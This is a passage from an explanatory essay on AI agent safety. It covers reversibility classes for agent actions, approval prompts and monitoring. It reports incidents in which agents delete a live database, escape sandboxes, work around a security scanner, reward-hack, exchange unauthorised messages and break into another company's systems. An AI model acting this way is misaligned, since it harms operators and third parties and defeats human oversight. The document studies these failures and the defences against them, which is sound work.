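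How much damage an action does depends on local facts that an agent can't determine from general knowledge. The same command can delete a disposable test database or a live one. Deleting a broken database and building a new one may be a good repair on a test system, but an agent that does this on a live system makes the same mistake as the robot that clears drawings off the architect's floor. Long tasks also give the agent more chances to go wrong.

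### A deleted database

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in April 2026. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it in nine seconds during a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours and cut rental companies off from their bookings. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later.

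When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had deleted a storage volume to fix a credential mismatch. It had assumed that deletion was an acceptable repair and that it could make that decision alone. Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, and in its explanation the agent listed the rules it had broken.

Such a confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write an equally fluent account of its motives whatever produced the behaviour. But the case shows that an agent can break a rule in its instructions and afterwards describe correctly how the rule applied.

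### Limiting what the agent can reach

Narrower permissions might have saved the PocketOS database. If the agent's credentials had let it read and correct bookings but not delete storage, the system would have rejected the command. This protection is more dependable than an instruction because it doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. But it requires keeping every other credential out of the agent's reach, and someone has to work out in advance which permissions the job needs. Even without permission to delete, an agent allowed to correct one booking may also be able to overwrite all of them with wrong values.

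Backups help with mistakes that nobody foresaw, provided the agent's account can't delete or change them. But they can't recall a sent email, and they restore only the data that existed when they were made. If a company copies its database at midnight and an agent deletes it at six in the evening, the copy is missing 18 hours of bookings. Slow damage is harder to repair. An agent that gets one price wrong each day may go unnoticed for two months, by which time a company that keeps its backups for 30 days has no clean copy left.

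### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed a standard way to describe these differences. They published it in November 2026 with software that puts each tool call into one of five classes, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. An action counts as fully restorable only if all of the following hold:

- somebody has recorded the earlier state in full;
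- the agent's own account can write that state back, without another person's help;
- nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

Suppose a car rental company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records and notify the affected customers. The table classifies the steps using Waghmare and Sufi's definitions and gives the policy they suggest for each class.

| Step | Class | Reason | Suggested policy |
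|---|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates | R0, no effect | The step only reads data | Go ahead |
| Edit a private settings file after saving a copy | R1, restorable | The agent can put the copy back | Go ahead, then tell the user |
| Create a table for the merged records | R2, compensable | Deleting the table gets close enough to the earlier state | Ask, or use an allowance agreed in advance |
| Change the booking program's password | R3, hard to recover | A mistake could lock people out until somebody repairs it | Ask every time |
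| Delete the duplicates | R4, irreversible | The database saves the change at once and keeps no earlier version | Never without a person's authorisation |
| Email the customers | R4, irreversible | Nobody can make the customers unread it | Never without a person's authorisation |

The company can move the deletion to R1 by saving the records first. The save must succeed before the deletion starts, and if it fails, the deletion goes back to R4. The email stays at R4 because a saved copy can't undo a disclosure. If the agent writes one script that deletes the records and sends the emails, the whole script is R4, since the most serious effect determines the class. A tool the software doesn't recognise also counts as R4.

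These labels depend on a judgement about each tool. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 real tools with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings. Of the review's 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. The differences arose partly from different ways of counting side effects, such as a notification sent when a record changes. A reviewer who had not worked on the project might well have disagreed more with the draft.

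Restoring the earlier state can also do harm. Suppose the agent edits a shared document, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then undoes its edit by restoring the copy it saved beforehand. The colleague's paragraph disappears. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A program that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the program left the decision to a person.

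In a similar test with a database, the agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with the new row. This error is easy to miss because the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check for successful restoration would have passed.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a program that blocks any action it can't find a good way to undo. For each action an agent proposes, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and scores each step from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. For example, if the agent can cancel a booking only by paying a fee that the designer has counted as a loss of 0.3, the score is at most 0.7 and POLAR blocks the booking.

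On simulated customer service tasks, POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of business. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks, on a scale with a maximum of 1. On retail tasks, one of the stronger models' scores fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The score measures completed tasks, so it can't show how much harm POLAR prevented. But the losses illustrate Ray and colleagues' earlier objection to defining safety as reversibility, since customers often want things done that can't be undone.

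### Asking the user

Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore asks a person about R2, R3 and R4 actions by default instead of refusing them. They estimated the burden of these requests by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counting how often the software would have stopped to ask under different rules. In some runs, the agent had followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in material it read. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 such cases.

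| When the system asks | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before anything that changes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| By class, with a stricter rule after the agent has read data | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

Sorting by class produced no fewer prompts than asking before every change. It caught more harmful actions only because of the stricter rule that, once the agent has read something, any call that could send data outside counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. All 11 additional cases depended on counting a web page visit as such a call.

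The class system prompted the user about 1.6 times per harmless run. Somebody who gives an agent 100 small tasks a day would answer about 157 prompts, nearly all for harmless actions. The replay assumes that the user reads every prompt, but someone who has approved several hundred in a row may stop reading, much as the operator in the Uber test car stopped watching the road. Prompting less often reduces that danger, but in the replay the rule with the fewest prompts missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions.

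### A model that kept going

A person can also approve every step carefully and still miss harm that only the whole sequence causes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI then let some employees use it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not revealed.

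In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which told entrants to post to a public website. The sandbox should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up when it blocked them, but this model kept trying for an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox, and posted its results.

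OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already copied the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it. The post was an R4 action by Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, although its content was harmless.

How long the model ran matters for testing, because an evaluation that stopped after 30 minutes would have shown it staying inside its sandbox. Short tests can also miss a constant risk. If a model has a 0.5 percent chance of crossing a boundary in each hour, one-hour tests will catch it in one of 200 runs on average, while a 48-hour job has about a 21 percent chance of a violation. If the model keeps learning about its surroundings as it works, the risk may be much higher in the 48th hour than in the first.

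In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked the attempt, and the model worked around the scanner, writing in its comments that it was doing so. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and trained this one to retain them better. A new monitor reviews the whole session instead of one action at a time, and can pause the work and alert the user.

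To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small number of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out and did nothing, but a rating based on what it would have done might have been more severe.

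OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. Like the shifted images that Pomerleau used to train ALVINN, the new evaluations prepare the system only for mistakes somebody has already seen or imagined. OpenAI says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so it relies on limited release and the ability to pause.

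### Harm during training

These failures all involved models that had finished training. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks also runs code written by partly trained models, thousands of times, to test whether it works. Any file that code deletes is lost, whether or not the deletion earned any reward.

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would do damage in this setting when they were rewarded only for solving ordinary programming problems. The researchers added descriptions of different scenarios to the model's instructions. In one scenario, a developer named Bob worries that another team's new model, stored in a certain file, will make all his work worthless. In the published example, the model solves the programming problem it is given and adds a line that deletes the other team's file.

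Zhang and colleagues wrote 108 such descriptions. A third contained explicit instructions to do something harmful, a third contained hints, and a third contained only background information like Bob's worry. The researchers trained eight models and recorded the share of descriptions for which at least one harmful act occurred during training. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 100 percent with explicit instructions, 85.6 percent with hints and 74.4 percent with background information alone. The other seven scored between 3.3 and 29.2 percent with background information alone. The two lowest scores came from models that reason at length before answering, although the researchers could do only one run of each.

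The scoring makes rare behaviour look common, because a single harmful program among thousands is enough to count. That is the right measure for someone whose file might be deleted, but it doesn't show that the model is usually destructive. The models were also all small, and the descriptions were written to tempt them. The experiment does show that a correct reward for the task is not enough to keep training harmless, since the reward did not depend on the files.

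Developers try to contain the damage agents can do by running their code in sandboxes. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a sandbox system built to train ROME, an open-source agent that learned from more than a million recorded runs. Each task gets its own sandbox, so an agent that damages files there should affect nothing else, and rules limit each sandbox's network access.

### The incident at OpenAI

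In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's review, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the incident partly to the test and partly to earlier training.

The test contained 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Some of those may have had no known solution. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and those that spent the most effort on reasoning tried increasingly risky strategies.

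Training had probably made this more likely. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or grading code and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what happened in the tests. That caution is reasonable, because nobody has trained the same model without it for comparison. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messages resulted from training that allowed agents to work together.

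The agents could often tell right from wrong. Some wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and refused to take part. Another paused because it judged an action to be outside its instructions, then went ahead when a different agent sent it the word "GO", as if that agent had the authority to approve the action.

The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI's customers had. In a later evaluation, adding the public product's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The test conditions were more dangerous than those of public use, and the harm occurred before any release, whereas the long-running model's tests had been too mild to reveal what would happen in use.

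Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One team noticed some of the behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI had systems that monitor a model's written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

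OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its largest planned training run remained on hold after the pause. OpenAI also began monitoring all reinforcement learning with tools on models at or above a certain capability level. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

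### Rewarding an agent for stopping

The change that bears most directly on the agents' behaviour is OpenAI's expanding use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These rewards could discourage forbidden shortcuts. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On an impossible task, honest work receives 0, while a forbidden shortcut with a 1 percent chance of fooling the grader has an expected reward of 0.01, so training favours the shortcut. If stopping receives 0.2, the shortcut has the higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above 20 percent.

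The same reward would also teach an agent to abandon a legitimate problem that it had a 15 percent chance of solving. The long-running model disproved a famous conjecture because it kept working on a hard problem. A grader can avoid discouraging such persistence by giving the reward only when the task is impossible, but then somebody has to know which tasks are impossible, and that was unclear for the 198 unsolved ones. When Lv and colleagues taught an agent to decline impossible tasks, they could identify those tasks because they knew which tools they had disabled.

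The blogger thezvi, in *What Happened*, argues that OpenAI should have caught the problem earlier, since it gave models impossible tasks without checking the tasks and offered no reward for pointing out the error. The post suggests giving each task to an already released model first and examining any task that it never solves. This test would have flagged the 198 tasks, but it can't distinguish an impossible task from one that only a stronger model can solve, so people would still have to inspect each flagged task.

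### Since August

Other companies have had similar trouble. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also paused training and that the independent evaluation group METR would review its incidents. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. OpenAI described a full safety case, like those in aviation, as an aspiration for now.

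EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped work again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after its monitors caught a research model that had gained limited internet access. The company's monitoring and response were clearly better than in the spring, when weeks passed between the first signs and proper action, but the sandbox had failed again.

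In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI accepts that sandboxes alone can't contain the most capable models. It now trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape. If a research model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work automatically. A separate control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. On the same day, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, and was seeking a court order requiring safeguards.

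### Unsafe exploration or reward hacking?

OpenAI describes the agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks as reward hacking and calls them a primary cause of the incident. Fortune (2026) interprets the technical report the same way. The agents looked for answers instead of solving the problems, and they reasoned at length about how the grader worked. In Amodei and colleagues' terms, the fault would then lie in the objective, which counted a stolen answer as a success. Better knowledge of the world would not have helped, because agents that knew more about computer systems would have been better at breaking into them.

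The extra effort did not increase the agents' reward, which counts against this reading. Most of them already had the answer that the grader checked for. They kept going because a public description of the test included a check on how an agent found the answer, which OpenAI's internal version did not have. This was still attempted reward hacking, but a mistaken belief about how an unfamiliar environment would reward the agents prolonged it.

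The incident arguably involved unsafe exploration. When familiar methods failed, the agents tried actions whose results they couldn't foresee, on systems where some of those results were permanent. They did this in long, organised sequences of the kind Amodei and colleagues had warned about in 2016. Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on August 8, suspected the key was that the incident happened while OpenAI was training a new model. OpenAI's full account, published later that month, only partly supports this. The risky habits grew during training, but the intrusion happened during evaluations.

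Hubinger distinguished in 2020 between exploration across episodes and exploration within an episode. During training, the model probed its surroundings and the updates strengthened whatever behaviour had been rewarded, so its discoveries shaped later behaviour. This is close to exploration across episodes, and better limits on what the model could reach would have been a safe exploration measure in the ordinary sense. During the evaluations, each agent explored only to finish its own task, but the messages let one agent use what another had found, so discoveries passed from run to run without further training.

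Some of the agents' reasoning counts against calling this an exploration accident. Several wrote that the action they were considering was probably unauthorised and then continued, whereas a robot that steps off the landing doesn't know it will fall. These agents were less sure whether the action would work than whether it was allowed. Reward hacking better describes their motive. Exploration describes how that motive, which usually leads agents to copy an answer from a public website, led them this time to another company's servers.

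The two readings imply different repairs. If the incident was only reward hacking, rewarding agents for stopping on impossible tasks should prevent a repeat. However, an agent with a correct reward and a hard, solvable task could still damage something while looking for a solution, as the models trained by Zhang and colleagues did without any reward for the damage. If the incident was only unsafe exploration, a stronger sandbox should be enough, but the agents inside it would still cheat where they could, and training would keep reinforcing the cheating until an agent found another gap in the sandbox. OpenAI is working on both repairs, and the second pause in September suggests that neither was complete by then.
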